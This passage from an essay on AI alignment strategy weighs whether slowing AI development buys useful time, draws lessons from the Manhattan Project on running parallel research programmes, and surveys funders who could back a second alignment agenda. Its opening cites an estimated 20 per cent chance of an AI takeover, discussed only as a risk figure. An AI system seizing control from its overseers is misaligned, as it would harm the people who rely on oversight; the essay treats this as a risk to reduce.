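One commentator responding to Amodei put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20 per cent if the leading company were three months ahead. He thought the risk would be substantially lower if it were two or three years ahead and used the time well on safety. These are guesses, but they suggest why people who disagree about particular agendas might still agree that time is valuable.

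Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied three days after Amodei's essay that the industry as a whole didn't need a slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Other critics would slow or stop AI development for much longer, whatever the state of alignment research. They doubt that alignment can be solved at all, and think that confidence in a technical solution encourages companies to go faster.

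A slowdown could also hold back alignment research. If companies stopped training more capable models, researchers would have to wait for the systems they most need to test their methods on, and for better research agents. Companies could partly offset this delay by giving alignment teams more of the computing power they would otherwise have used for training.

Rivalry makes a slowdown hard to rely on. Ord points out that a race usually speeds up on news that a rival is close and slows down on news that the rival is far behind. American scientists knew so little about the German programme that in 1943 some of them began theoretical work on radioactive poisons because they feared Germany might already have them. The Americans might have worked less urgently if they had known that Germany had largely given up on a bomb in 1942. Evaluators inside AI companies could perhaps provide some of the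 reassurance the wartime scientists lacked, if the companies let them report what they saw.

So far the letter and the essay have mostly produced preparations and promises. A funder who counted on two extra years and funded only one agenda would have no alternative if companies sped up again after six months. Keeping a small team on a second agenda is safer, and the funder can decide how fast to expand it as the length of any slowdown becomes clearer.

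### Who could move people and money

A hedge also needs someone who can expand the backup when the favoured approach fails. Lenfle calls powerful central management indispensable for running several approaches together. The managers have to understand how the approaches relate, follow their progress, and decide when to stop one, combine several, add another or move resources between them. Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people with a view of the whole Manhattan Project, and they had the government's full support.

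Oppenheimer could also move people quickly because Los Alamos had no settled structure, and responsibilities could change overnight. A weekly colloquium for all the scientific staff kept them informed about one another's work and how it fitted together, which must have made it easier to switch groups.

Nobody in alignment has comparable authority. Coefficient Giving can move large sums within weeks, but its grantees employ the researchers. A researcher who prefers the old agenda can stay with it or leave the field. AI companies can reassign their own staff and computing power, but not anyone else's. Governments could in principle direct a national programme, though many of the best researchers work for private companies.

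Large grants persuade people to move. Resolution drew researchers from two existing organizations. Its grant also includes a small budget for alignment research by others, which its staff can use to support an alternative they come across. This puts them in an awkward position, because a team that fully believed in the alternative would presumably be working on it.

The lack of central control is useful for small grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the software developer Jaan Tallinn, lets about 40 people each approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The organizers of Lightcone Commons, a newer platform where several donors fund projects together, hope to hold a funding round every month. Researchers can take an idea that one evaluator dislikes to another, much as Oliphant took the British findings to Lawrence when Briggs ignored them.

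Few funders can pay for an agenda at the expensive stage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire main round in 2026 recommended about $63 million across 115 grants, well under half of what Resolution received. Only Coefficient Giving and perhaps two or three other funders could pay for a second organization of Resolution's size, and they would probably want its researchers to have access to a leading company's models. These funders and companies could agree now on which backup agenda they would expand first, who would lend it staff and computing power, and what result would lead them to act, such as a major alignment method failing on a new generation of models.
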